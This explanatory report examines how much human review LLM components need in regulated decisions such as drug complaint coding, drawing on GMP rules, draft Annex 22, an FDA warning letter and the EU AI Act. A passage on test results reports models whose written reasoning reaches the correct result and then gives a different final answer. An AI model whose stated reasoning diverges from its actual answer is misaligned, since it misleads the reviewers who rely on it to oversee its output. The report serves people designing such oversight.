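# Human review of LLM components that lack technical controls in regulated decisions

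## LLM subsystems, technical controls and human review

Human review of AI output means that a qualified person checks what a model has produced before an organisation acts on it. The models discussed here are large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text in response to text. Drug makers, banks, insurers and public authorities have begun to build LLMs into the systems they use to make decisions about medicines, loans, claims and people's rights. A mistake in these decisions can injure someone or cost them money they are owed, so regulators care who checks the output and how.

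When nothing in the software constrains or checks an LLM, the usual position is that a person must check everything. Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026) take this position for drug manufacturing in *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*. They argue that an LLM subsystem without controls needs "full human oversight" because LLMs can hallucinate, or produce fluent falsehoods. They require this even though they are writing for manufacturers who want to automate more of their work.

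### Who decides, the person or the software

An LLM subsystem is the part of a larger computer system in which an LLM produces the output. The rest is mostly ordinary software. For example, when a patient emails a drug maker about a broken tablet, one program stores the message and gives it a number, an LLM proposes a severity rating, and another program writes that rating into the record and puts the case in a queue. Engineers can test the two ordinary programs and expect the results to hold, because the same input always gives the same output.

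An LLM may give different outputs for the same input. Bechmann and Albrechtsen explain that firms can suppress this variation by configuring the model for repeatable answers, or by storing each answer and returning it when the same input comes back. Repeatability is useful, but it does not ensure that the answers are correct.

A regulated decision is one for which the law or a supervisory authority prescribes who may make it, on what grounds, or what record must be kept. Examples include releasing a batch of tablets for sale, refusing a loan and ending a welfare benefit. An LLM can be used in such a decision in two ways. In decision support, a person decides, and the model's output is one of the things they consider. The drug industry's first uses of LLMs were decision support, such as brainstorming, help with writing and summaries. In automated decision-making, the output takes effect without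 further human action. For instance, a complaint goes into the slow queue because the model rated it minor.

Drug factories already automate some decisions, such as rejecting defective vials. Cameras inspect the vials, and older kinds of machine learning sort the structured data into outcomes known in advance. Bechmann and Albrechtsen expect LLMs to extend automation to work that is mostly text, such as checking batch records, handling deviations (departures from an approved procedure) and coding complaints.

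The boundary is less clear in practice than in the definitions. If an employee must click "approve" before any rating counts, the system is formally decision support. But if the employee approves whatever appears on the screen, the output takes effect much as it would with nobody there. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hubmayr, in *What You're Not Told by AI*, attributes it to the output's appearance, because a complete, well-structured document lacks the surface signs of error that would make a careful reader stop.

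### Good manufacturing practice and the quality unit

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules for making medicines. In the United States, these rules are in parts 210 and 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes how companies have moved since the 1970s from paper to computers and, recently, to AI to meet them.

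Every drug maker under good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules must have a quality unit, the department legally required to approve or reject its procedures, specifications and batches. Existing GMP rules therefore already determined who reviews an AI system's output, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied them in April 2026. In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a Michigan maker of homeopathic products, the agency faulted the firm for using AI agents to create specifications, procedures and production records without reviewing the results. If the firm resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for GMP work.

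GMP also calls for validation, which means documented evidence that a system performs as required for its intended use. Even a model with excellent scores on general tests is not validated for sorting a company's complaints until that company has tested it on complaints like its own.

European regulators have drafted rules specifically for AI in PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a proposed annex to the European GMP guidelines. (PIC/S, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, is an international grouping of medicines inspectorates.) Under the draft, companies should not use LLMs in critical applications, defined as those with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They may use LLMs in other applications if qualified and trained staff take responsibility for the suitability of the output, an arrangement that *Annex 22* calls human-in-the-loop.

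The exclusion of LLMs may be dropped. *Good manufacturing practice*, the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) announcement of a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026, reported support among those consulted for potentially allowing them. The agency asked experts what human oversight is still necessary once a company has installed guardrails, which are software checks on a model's inputs or outputs. In minutes from June 2026, EMA (2026) expected to publish the annex in early 2027.

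### Five strategies for controlling a risk

The vocabulary for controls comes from the pharmaceutical industry. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), a professional association, publishes the GAMP series of guides on computerised systems. In July 2025 it added a 290-page volume on artificial intelligence (ISPE, 2025). Stockton, Staib and Heitmann (2025), who led the work on the volume, present it in *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems* as a reference for companies, their suppliers and regulators. The volume is guidance and is not legally binding.

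Bechmann and Albrechtsen build on the guide's five strategies for controlling a risk: elimination, substitution, technical controls, procedural controls and behavioural controls. Elimination removes the source of the risk, as when a company rules out any model with potential security exploits. Substitution replaces the source with something safer, such as a less capable model whose output is easier to explain. A technical control is a mechanism built into the system that prevents, blocks or flags bad output without relying on a person's attention. One example is software that compares the batch number in the model's output with the company's records and stops the case if the two differ. A procedural control is a written rule about what people must do, such as requiring a second signature on every complaint the system has rated minor. Behavioural controls work on people's habits and skills,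 for instance by training reviewers to look for what a fluent explanation leaves out.

Some of these ideas predate LLMs. In MHRA's *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015), an inspector at the UK medicines regulator recommended "behavioural, procedural and technical steps" against unreliable records. The fuller list of five closely resembles the *Hierarchy of Controls* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which ranks ways of protecting workers from a hazard. Elimination and substitution come first, then engineering controls such as ventilation, then administrative rules, and finally protective equipment. The order depends largely on how much effort each measure requires from people. The best engineering controls need minimal action from the user, while rules and protective equipment require significant and continuing effort from workers and supervisors.

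Human review ranks low in the hierarchy of controls. A requirement to check every output is a procedural control, and it works only as long as reviewers pay attention. CDC recommends administrative rules and protective equipment while employers are putting better measures in place, and says the equipment is necessary where those measures cannot do enough. Full review of an LLM without technical controls similarly substitutes for controls that a company has not built yet or that nobody knows how to build. The comparison gives a company a reason to look for technical controls first, but it is not evidence that any particular software will outperform a careful reviewer.

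### Why "be accurate" is not a technical control

Many LLM systems include instructions in the prompt (the text the software sends to the model with each case) to be accurate, not invent facts and follow the procedure. Many also warn users that the output may contain mistakes. Companies sometimes list both as safeguards. Tracing what happens to a wrong answer after the model produces it shows how much protection they provide.

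The instruction alone does not stop the wrong rating. The words "be accurate" went into the same model as the complaint and may have made a good answer somewhat more likely, but no separate component checks the answer, so a wrong rating moves on to the next step just as a right one would. The warning is a weak behavioural control, because it works only if somebody reads it, believes it and acts on it, even on the four-hundredth case of the month. With the batch-number check, the software stops the case whether or not anyone is paying attention. Bechmann and Albrechtsen use the word guardrail in this strict sense, for "enforceable constraints" that work by analysing the input or the output.

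Some measures fall between these cases. A company can have the software fetch the relevant procedure and put it into the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation), or train the model further on examples of correct answers (fine-tuning). Neither blocks any output, but Bechmann and Albrechtsen count both among their seven layers of control, while granting that retrieval does not eliminate hallucinations. Counting them as controls seems right, so long as the company has measured how far the error rate falls and keeps the configuration fixed afterwards. A long prompt that defines each severity class could also count if the company tests it in the same way. A bare instruction to be accurate gives the model no information about the task, and a company has no grounds for relying on it without testing its effect.

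A company can have excellent technical controls on the format of an LLM's output and none on the judgement in it. For example, a check that the model has returned one of the permitted ratings will stop "moderate-ish" but pass a wrong "low", because "low" is a permitted rating.

### A running example: 10,000 complaints

A drug maker receives 10,000 complaints a year about its products. An LLM reads each complaint and assigns it a severity class, with a short rationale. The class determines how quickly the company investigates. A report of the wrong tablet in a pack needs immediate investigation, unlike a report of a broken tablet. All the figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic of review and don't describe any real company or model.

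| Quantity | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Complaints a year | 10,000 |
| Time to classify one complaint by hand | 20 minutes |
| Share of the LLM's classifications that are wrong | 3% |
| Time for one careful review | 14 minutes |
| Share of errors that a careful review catches | 70% |
| Time to correct one error | 15 minutes |

At these rates, the model misclassifies 300 complaints a year. If reviewers carefully review all 10,000, they notice 210 of the errors and miss 90. The detection rate, the share of reviewed wrong outputs that a reviewer notices, is 70%. The 90 missed errors are escaped errors, wrong outputs that take effect because no control or reviewer stopped them.

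Bechmann and Albrechtsen suggest automating complaint coding, among other tasks, but the draft annex might not allow an LLM to do it at all. The impact on patient safety looks direct if a wrong "low" classification delays an investigation while patients keep taking the wrong tablets. The case for calling the use non-critical is much stronger if a trained person reads each complaint in full and sets the class, and the model's proposal only helps with the paperwork.

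### How much a person checks

In full review, a qualified person checks every output before it takes effect. The draft annex comes closest to requiring this in a clause on models that inform a human decision and that a company has tested less thoroughly than it otherwise would. Depending on how critical the process is and how much testing the model has had, PIC/S would expect "a consistent review and/or test of every output" for these models. The annex's main provisions exclude LLMs, but *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, an explainer from the GMP training provider ECA, also applies the clause to LLMs in non-critical work.

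Sampled review covers only a chosen or random share of the outputs. If the drug maker checks a random 5% of its complaints, the 500 in the sample will contain about 15 of the year's 300 errors, and the other 285 will take effect unreviewed. Sampling therefore stops few errors, but it is a good way to estimate how many there are. The estimate will be too low if reviewers miss errors in the sample. For example, reviewers who catch 70% of them will report an error rate of 2.1% when the true rate is 3%. Bechmann and Albrechtsen propose a sampling method that gives the same case to the system and to a human assessor and records how often the two agree. An assessor who works without seeing the model's answer cannot approve it without checking, although some of the disagreements will be the assessor's mistakes.

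In review by exception, the system passes routine cases and sends a person only those it flags. Under the draft annex, which has a simple version of this for the models within its scope, a company should consider having the system mark a case "undecided" when the model's confidence score is very low. Review by exception can save a lot of labour, but the flagging is itself a technical control, so a company whose LLM subsystem has no technical controls cannot use it. Even with a flag in place, the person never sees an error that the model produced with high confidence.

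After-the-fact monitoring examines results in bulk once they have taken effect. This is too late for the individual case, but it can reveal errors that case-by-case review misses. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an example in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 column in Pharmaceutical Online. A European drug company had an AI tool that rated the risk of deviations, and its quality team approved every rating. Each one looked reasonable, but when Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings by site, they found that one site had never received anything above medium. The developers had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing plant, and this site did packaging. Its reports lacked words such as "sterile" that the tool associated with serious problems, and some of the deviations the tool had rated low or medium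 were in fact high-risk.

This is one adviser's account of one client, and it gives no error counts, but nothing about the mechanism is specific to that company. The quality team reviewed every rating individually, and each looked plausible, so they missed a fault that was visible only as a pattern across ratings. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data was not used to train it.

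## Why output from an untested component has to be checked

The quality team in Bhandari's example read every rating and still missed the fault, so full review does not guarantee correct output. It is still justified because a company that does not know how often a component goes wrong has no good reason to act on any of its outputs until they have been checked.

### Two grounds for relying on an output

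Suppose the drug maker with 10,000 complaints a year starts using its LLM without having tested it, and the model rates the first complaint as minor. The company could justify putting that complaint in the slow queue if it had evidence about the model, such as a trial on several hundred earlier complaints in which the model rarely rated a serious one as minor, or if someone checked the rating against the complaint. The company has no evidence about the model, so it needs the check. It needs to check the ratings of the second complaint and the two-hundredth for the same reason.

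Checking only a random sample of the ratings does not solve the problem. The company can draw conclusions about the unchecked ratings only because the sample measures the model's error rate, which means the company has started testing the model. If it samples from the first day, unchecked ratings take effect before it has any results to justify them.

The output has to be checked, but not necessarily by a person. Validated software that could tell a correct severity class from a wrong one would work just as well, and people do the checking because the company has no such software. A check is needed only where a wrong output matters, so a suggested slide title can be accepted without one. The same reasoning applies to reviewers, who are also an untested component if the company has never measured how many errors they catch.

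Bechmann and Albrechtsen base their demand for full human oversight only on the facts that an LLM's output can vary and that the model can hallucinate. Those facts don't justify full review on their own, because they would also be true of a component that hallucinated once in ten million cases, and no company would read all of that component's output. Full review is justified only if the company also doesn't know how often the model is wrong, or knows that it is wrong too often.

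### The rule for drug makers

US drug regulations have long required companies to check the input and output of their computer systems for accuracy. Under paragraph (b) of eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment*, the degree and frequency of checking must be "based on the complexity and reliability of the computer or related system".

Several drug makers asked the FDA to exempt validated systems from input/output checks, arguing that these systems needed no routine checking. FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.400 Computerized Drug Processing; Input/Output Checking* (1982) explains that the agency refused because, in its experience, errors also occurred in validated systems, through faulty input, programming mistakes, equipment faults and human error. Insufficient checks had led to several recalls. The agency did not require companies to check everything, however. Software that screens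 data on entry could reduce the manual work, and the right amount of checking depended on the system's complexity and built-in controls.

An untested LLM with no guardrails does badly on each of these factors because it is complex, nobody has established its reliability, and it has no built-in controls. This suggests that the company should check as much as it can, which means every output. That is an inference, since neither text mentions LLMs or says that any system needs every output checked. The FDA's refusal also matters to companies hoping to stop checking altogether, because it kept some checking in place even for validated systems.

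Paragraph (c) of the same section of the US rules covers steps that one person normally performs and another checks, such as weighing an ingredient. Automated equipment can replace the first person if the company maintains it as the section requires and one person checks that it performed the step properly.

The European rule is narrower. Under clause 6 of the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), critical data entered by hand needs an additional accuracy check, by a second operator or by "validated electronic means". The clause does not cover a system's output, so it applies to LLMs only by analogy. It does, however, allow software to replace the second operator if the company has validated the software. A draft revision, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, drops the second operator. Where applicable, the system itself would check whether an entry is plausible, for example, within the expected range,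 and alert the user if it is not.

Draft *Annex 22* comes closest to stating outright that a company takes on other duties when it tests a model less. The draft is not final and would exclude LLMs from critical applications. Clause 3.3 covers models that inform a human decision "where the effort to test such model has been diminished". The company should then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any manual process. Clause 10.5 would also have the company keep records, and raises the possibility of reviewing every output.

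Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, calls this an inverse relationship, in which a company needs more assurance about the people when it has less about the model. That seems the right reading, although PIC/S wrote "may imply" and left companies to judge when a review of every output is needed. The monitoring duty in clause 3.3 also addresses the concern about untested reviewers, since the company needs evidence about the operator once the operator is the main control.

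### Aircraft and cars

Aviation has the clearest version of the rule. Engineers who write aircraft software follow the standard DO-178C. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools they use, such as programs that generate code or look for errors in it. Under FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), applicants for certification should satisfy the objectives of both standards where they apply. Qualifying a tool means showing, with documented evidence, that it is reliable enough for a particular project.

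A team must qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required step, unless it independently verifies the tool's output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from a user group for aviation software standards, gives the example of compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run. Safety-critical projects typically don't qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled software. The evidence required to qualify a tool depends on the harm the tool could do. A tool that could miss an error but not introduce one must meet 14 objectives, while a code generator must meet 76 if nobody reviews its output before it goes into the most safety-critical software.

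Verifying the output is not quite as good as qualifying the tool, however. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, points out that a team with a qualified code generator may be able to skip some later testing, whereas a team that only verifies the generated code has to do all of it. Similarly, a company that reviews 10,000 complaint ratings has checked those ratings, but it learns nothing more about the model unless it records and analyses the corrections.

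Pothon also reports that checking output with a second tool has worked when engineers can fully define that output in advance, as with a configuration file, while more complex code also needs people to read it. By the same reasoning, a tool could check a batch number, but a person would also need to review a severity rating.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect. An aviation team verifies a piece of generated code before the aircraft flies and then uses it for years. An LLM that sorts complaints produces new output every day, so a company that chooses to check the output instead of testing the LLM has to keep checking every day. Engineers can also run code to see if it works, but a reviewer can't test a severity rating that way and can only compare one judgement with another.

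Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, whether a software tool needs qualification also depends on whether its errors would be prevented or caught. Engineers first decide whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. They then grade their confidence that something would prevent or catch the resulting bad output. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* lists the grades as high, medium and everything else. A tool needs no qualification if confidence is high, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* explains, but at any lower grade, a tool that could introduce or miss an error must be qualified.

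The check therefore has to be reliable. The careful reviewers in the running example miss three errors in ten. ISO 26262 does not set a percentage for "high" confidence, but it would be hard to say that their check inspires it. By the car industry's logic, this company would have to review every rating and test the model as well.

### Why testing an LLM settles less than it should

Testing the model is the obvious alternative to checking all of its output. Drapeau names five properties of LLMs, some more serious than others, that make test results harder to rely on.

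One reason to check the output is that it can vary between runs. An LLM produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece from weighted possibilities, so the same complaint may get a different rating on a second run. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule for rearranging letters. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The Google researchers put each question to 18 models six times. They then calculated how often a model was right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four variants four times.

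| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

These are not error rates for sorting complaints, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and more than half of the questions include an image. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure.

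The stricter measure also exaggerates the problem for a company that runs each complaint through the model once. If the model is wrong 3% of the time, the company gets 300 errors a year whether the model always fails on the same kinds of complaint or fails at random. The company can find consistent errors by testing and write a rule for those cases, but random errors could occur on any complaint. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

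Results on similar questions were also a weak guide. When one of the 12 best models made an error in a group of four variants, it usually got only one wrong, and failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others. If the same is true of complaints, a correct rating for one complaint about a cracked tablet is a poor reason to skip checking the next.

Users also cannot inspect the training data. A test means little if the answers were in that data, so draft *Annex 22* would require companies to show that their test cases were not used in training. Drapeau considers this unprovable for a model that a vendor trained on much of the web, but that looks too pessimistic for many uses. The draft suggests collecting test data after training has finished, and a drug maker can do so with complaints that arrived after the vendor froze the model, as long as the vendor discloses the date.

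The lack of a trustworthy confidence signal is more serious. The probability an LLM assigns to each piece of text measures how likely the wording is, and the wording of a false statement can be very likely. Nor can a reviewer count on the model to express doubt in its answer. Kelly and colleagues used an LLM to label the failures, and it found hedging in 39% of those by Anthropic's models, 14% of those by Google's and 7% of those by OpenAI's. A second LLM found less. The researchers did not label correct answers, so it is unclear whether hedging is more common in wrong ones. The lack of a confidence signal is the main reason full review is still needed, because a company may know from testing that 3% of its 10,000 ratings are wrong without knowing which 300.

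When someone asks an LLM why it chose a rating, it generates more text, which may not describe the computation that produced the rating. *Humanity's First Exam* reports 132 failures on simple text procedures, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have approved it.

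Finally, the vendor can change the model. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash in June and July 2026 while selecting their questions. By the time they ran the main evaluation, Google had withdrawn that model and was sending its traffic to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left 3.5 Flash out. A drug maker relying on 3.5 Flash would have had test results for a model that no longer handled its requests.

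In aviation, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a team can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the version, the operating environment and the requirements are all identical. If the tool has changed, the team must analyse the impact and requalify whatever the change affects. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches software for errors, describes how awkward this is for a tool in active development, because each release that changes its capabilities may need requalification. Drug makers can deal with part of the problem in their contracts with service providers. The draft revision of *Annex 11* would have them agree on how new versions are released and on a chance to test them first. Drug makers can also run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, where the version changes only when they change it.

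### People vary too

Much of regulators' concern about LLMs is that their output varies, and draft *Annex 22* permits critical use only if identical input gives identical output. This condition achieves little on its own, because half of the shortfall in *Humanity's First Exam* came from answers that were wrong every time, and storing a wrong answer for reuse would make it permanent. Drug makers also validate processes that naturally vary. Drapeau gives the example of a potency test that uses living cells. Companies control the test by setting limits on its performance and monitoring it.

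The people who review the output also vary. *CogGym* (2026), a project that compares human and machine cognition, found that different people's answers to the same item varied markedly more than repeated answers from one model. This does not show how much one person's answer would change on a second reading. But a company that divides its complaints among six reviewers has variation between them, and it could not use them if variation alone were disqualifying.

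Under GMP, staff need not be uniform, but they must have training and experience suited to the job. Companies qualify them for particular tasks, monitor them and reassess them when conditions change. Drapeau proposes to treat AI in the same way, by qualifying a specific person to use a specific version of a system for one defined task. The model for this is the media fill, a test in which staff run a sterile filling line with nutrient broth in place of the drug, so that any contamination grows and becomes visible. The test gives a single pass or fail for the room and the staff together. For an LLM, the company would plant known faults in the output, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, and check whether the reviewer found them under realistic time pressure.

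In principle, a company can qualify a model as it would a person, and then check less of its output. A model can take a test of 5,000 complaints in an afternoon, which no employee could, and aviation's lowest qualification level requires no evidence about how a tool was made. But a model may not ask for help with a strange case, as a good employee usually would. A model's blind spot also affects every case, as it did at Bhandari's packaging site, while an employee's affects only the cases that employee handles. Finally, the pass mark is hard to set, because draft *Annex 22* would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, and Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured how often theirs makes errors.

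Drapeau also argues that a model cannot share accountability, because a named person must still sign. This is true, but it does not determine how much that person has to read. A head of quality who signs for a process with a well-tested model and a sampled review is just as accountable as one whose staff read every output. Accountability is a reason to have someone in charge, while the case for checking every output depends on the lack of evidence that the model is reliable, and weakens as a company gathers that evidence.

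### The Purolea letter

The best-known enforcement case on AI in drug manufacturing is less relevant to this argument than it appears. FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025. The firm's homeopathic products included one for shingles and one for genital herpes. According to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), dated 2 April, the firm told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with the regulations. The agents had created documents including the master production or control records, which set out how to make each product.

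The agency cited section 211.22(c), under which the quality unit approves or rejects procedures and specifications. According to the letter, a firm may use AI to help create documents but must then review them to ensure that they are accurate and comply with GMP. Purolea had not done this. The FDA also described the firm as relying too heavily on AI. Purolea had shipped products without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because its AI agent's output had never included it.

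AI was a small part of the problem. The investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the facility. Purolea had released products without testing them for microbes, had not properly tested its ingredients, and had not made sure anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA also considered the shingles and herpes products unapproved new drugs.

Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it wants to start again, it must first notify the FDA, which advises it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. Its quality unit would also have to clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent" that the company used for GMP work.

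That last demand is not a general rule of full review. It applies to one firm, which had shown almost no grasp of GMP, and a warning letter does not bind other firms. The letter also concerns documents that a quality unit must approve whoever drafts them. Section 211.22(c) would have required the same review if a consultant had written Purolea's specifications. The FDA did not discuss how a company should treat thousands of routine outputs from a system it has tested, or whether guardrails could reduce the checking.

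In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, Eglovitch (2026) interviewed Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, who did not think the FDA objected to drafting with AI. She thought the problem was that no one had reviewed the documents and no one at the firm knew enough to see what was wrong with them. The missing process validation supports her view. A reviewer can catch a false statement by comparing the document with the rules, but must already know about a requirement to notice that a required step is missing.

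## What the law requires of the human in each kind of decision

Purolea's quality unit had to approve the firm's specifications regardless of who drafted them or how well the AI agent performed in tests. Many other requirements for human review do depend on test performance. A company therefore needs to find out which legal duties apply regardless of risk before it rates the risk of an LLM subsystem, because a low rating does not remove those duties.

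Some rules require a person because nobody has shown that the system works. For example, the US rule that bases the amount of checking on a computer system's reliability lets a company with better evidence check less. Other rules reserve a decision for a person or give the people affected a right to human judgement. An applicant turned down by a French bank's model can usually insist that a person review the case, even if the model judges loans better than the bank's staff.

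To find the legal minimum for human review, a company can trace the output to where it takes effect. If the output settles something important about a particular person, such as a loan, a job or a benefit, data protection law probably gives that person rights. If a statute names who must decide, that person must make the decision. The company should then check whether its sector has rules on the technology itself. It should use a risk assessment only for what these rules leave open.

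In the running example, the severity class does not change the legal position of the patient who complained, so the right to a human decision probably does not apply. Drug manufacturing is also not among the high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act, which leaves GMP as the source of requirements for the human reviewer.

### Medicines

Draft *Annex 22* excludes LLMs from critical applications by name, so the exclusion would apply even to an LLM whose output was fully repeatable. PIC/S presents the exclusion as a consequence of two broader limits, on models whose output varies and on models that keep learning during operation.

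The exclusion concerns the reliability of LLMs. The draft gives patients no right to have a human read a batch record, and regulators could lift the exclusion if they became satisfied that companies can control LLMs.

For non-critical work, the draft makes qualified staff responsible for the outputs but does not say that they must read each one. A company could therefore argue that testing the model and reviewing a sample of outputs is enough, as long as a qualified person can explain why. An inspector might disagree and cite the clause on reviewing every output, and a company with no test results would have little evidence to support its position.

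The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA's (2026) notes of a February meeting with industry. At that meeting, trade associations asked regulators to allow LLMs in critical applications under "a robust risk-based framework". The regulators took no position on this request and warned the associations not to expect very detailed rules, because much depends on context and companies are ultimately responsible for compliance.

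In its comments on the draft, the pharmaceutical engineers' society ISPE (2025) argued that companies should be able to use LLMs in critical applications if they evaluate them rigorously and justify the use based on its risk. It called the division into critical and non-critical uses too crude, and pointed to international guidance that grades models on three levels by their impact on product quality. It also noted that the draft never explains what makes an impact "direct". ISPE wanted the amount of human review to depend on how critical the process is and how the model was tested. Automated monitoring could flag anomalies for experts, so they would not have to look at everything.

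The complaint about "direct" impact is well founded, because even the complaint coding in the running example is hard to classify. The argument for admitting LLMs is weaker as it stands. ISPE lists measures that suit generated text better than the draft's examples do, such as the Brier score, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. These measures could be used to test reliability, but the comments contain no results for an LLM in a critical application, so they don't show that one would be reliable there.

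The regulators had finished reviewing the comments by April 2026, according to a report from an industry conference (Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*). One question for experts at EMA's workshop on guardrails that summer was whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight is enough. If so, a more permissive annex could still keep part of the exclusion.

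No final text had appeared by 4 November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft. In February EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of the year, but by June it expected early 2027. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* explains that the end-of-2026 date still in the inspectors' work plan is the target for giving the European Commission a final text, which comes before publication.

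Until then, companies have to work from the rules in force, which do not mention LLMs. Some of those rules will remain as strict however good the models become. For example, a US drug maker cannot transfer its quality unit's authority to software by validating the software.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts its name on it, can exempt an Annex III system that performs only a narrow procedural task. The law firm Cooley notes that the provider must still register that system in an EU database.

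Article 14 is about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), reproduces the article in full. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
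- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". For most systems, it does not require anyone to review every output. Oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and testing. A provider with strong evidence and good technical controls can therefore justify lighter oversight, but every high-risk system must still allow for effective human oversight.

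Remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. When police search recorded material, Article 26 also forbids them to make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. Both rules apply however accurate the system is.

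Article 26 of the Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). An employee who spots a wrong credit score but is not allowed to change it lacks authority. One who has one minute to review a file that takes ten arguably lacks support, though the Act sets no minimum time.

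Deployers may organise their own staff within these limits. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make a decision about them. If they have reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to it under financial services law. The European Commission's copy of this text predates the 2026 amendments, but the duty to assign competent people is worded the same in the consolidated version of 27 July 2026, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

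A company that builds a high-risk system around another firm's LLM is itself the provider of that system. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through this situation with a bank's software and compliance teams, using a hypothetical system in which an LLM reads CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist. The bank would have to show that the whole system complies, but much of the necessary technical information belongs to the LLM's developer. If the developer withholds it, the recruiters who use the system may not know enough about its limits to oversee it. Article 14 requires them to understand those limits, so a company should find out what the developer will disclose before signing the contract.

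#### When the duties apply

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore moved the dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

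Systems already on the market by then can stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. A lender that introduces an LLM-based credit system in November 2027 might thus avoid Articles 14 and 26 for years. Relying on this would be risky, because replacing the underlying LLM could count as a significant change, and vendors replace their models often.

Cooley lists a later date, 2 August 2030, for systems intended for public authorities. In the Act as adopted in 2024, that date was a final deadline for such systems already on the market when the main duties began. A benefits agency that buys a new system in 2028 may therefore not have until 2030 to comply.

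#### The draft standard on human oversight

European standards bodies are writing a standard, prEN 18229-3, to help providers meet Article 14. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.) The German standards institute published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. As listed in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), it has three categories of oversight measure:

- retrospective review;
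- alert-triggered intervention;
- continuous monitoring.

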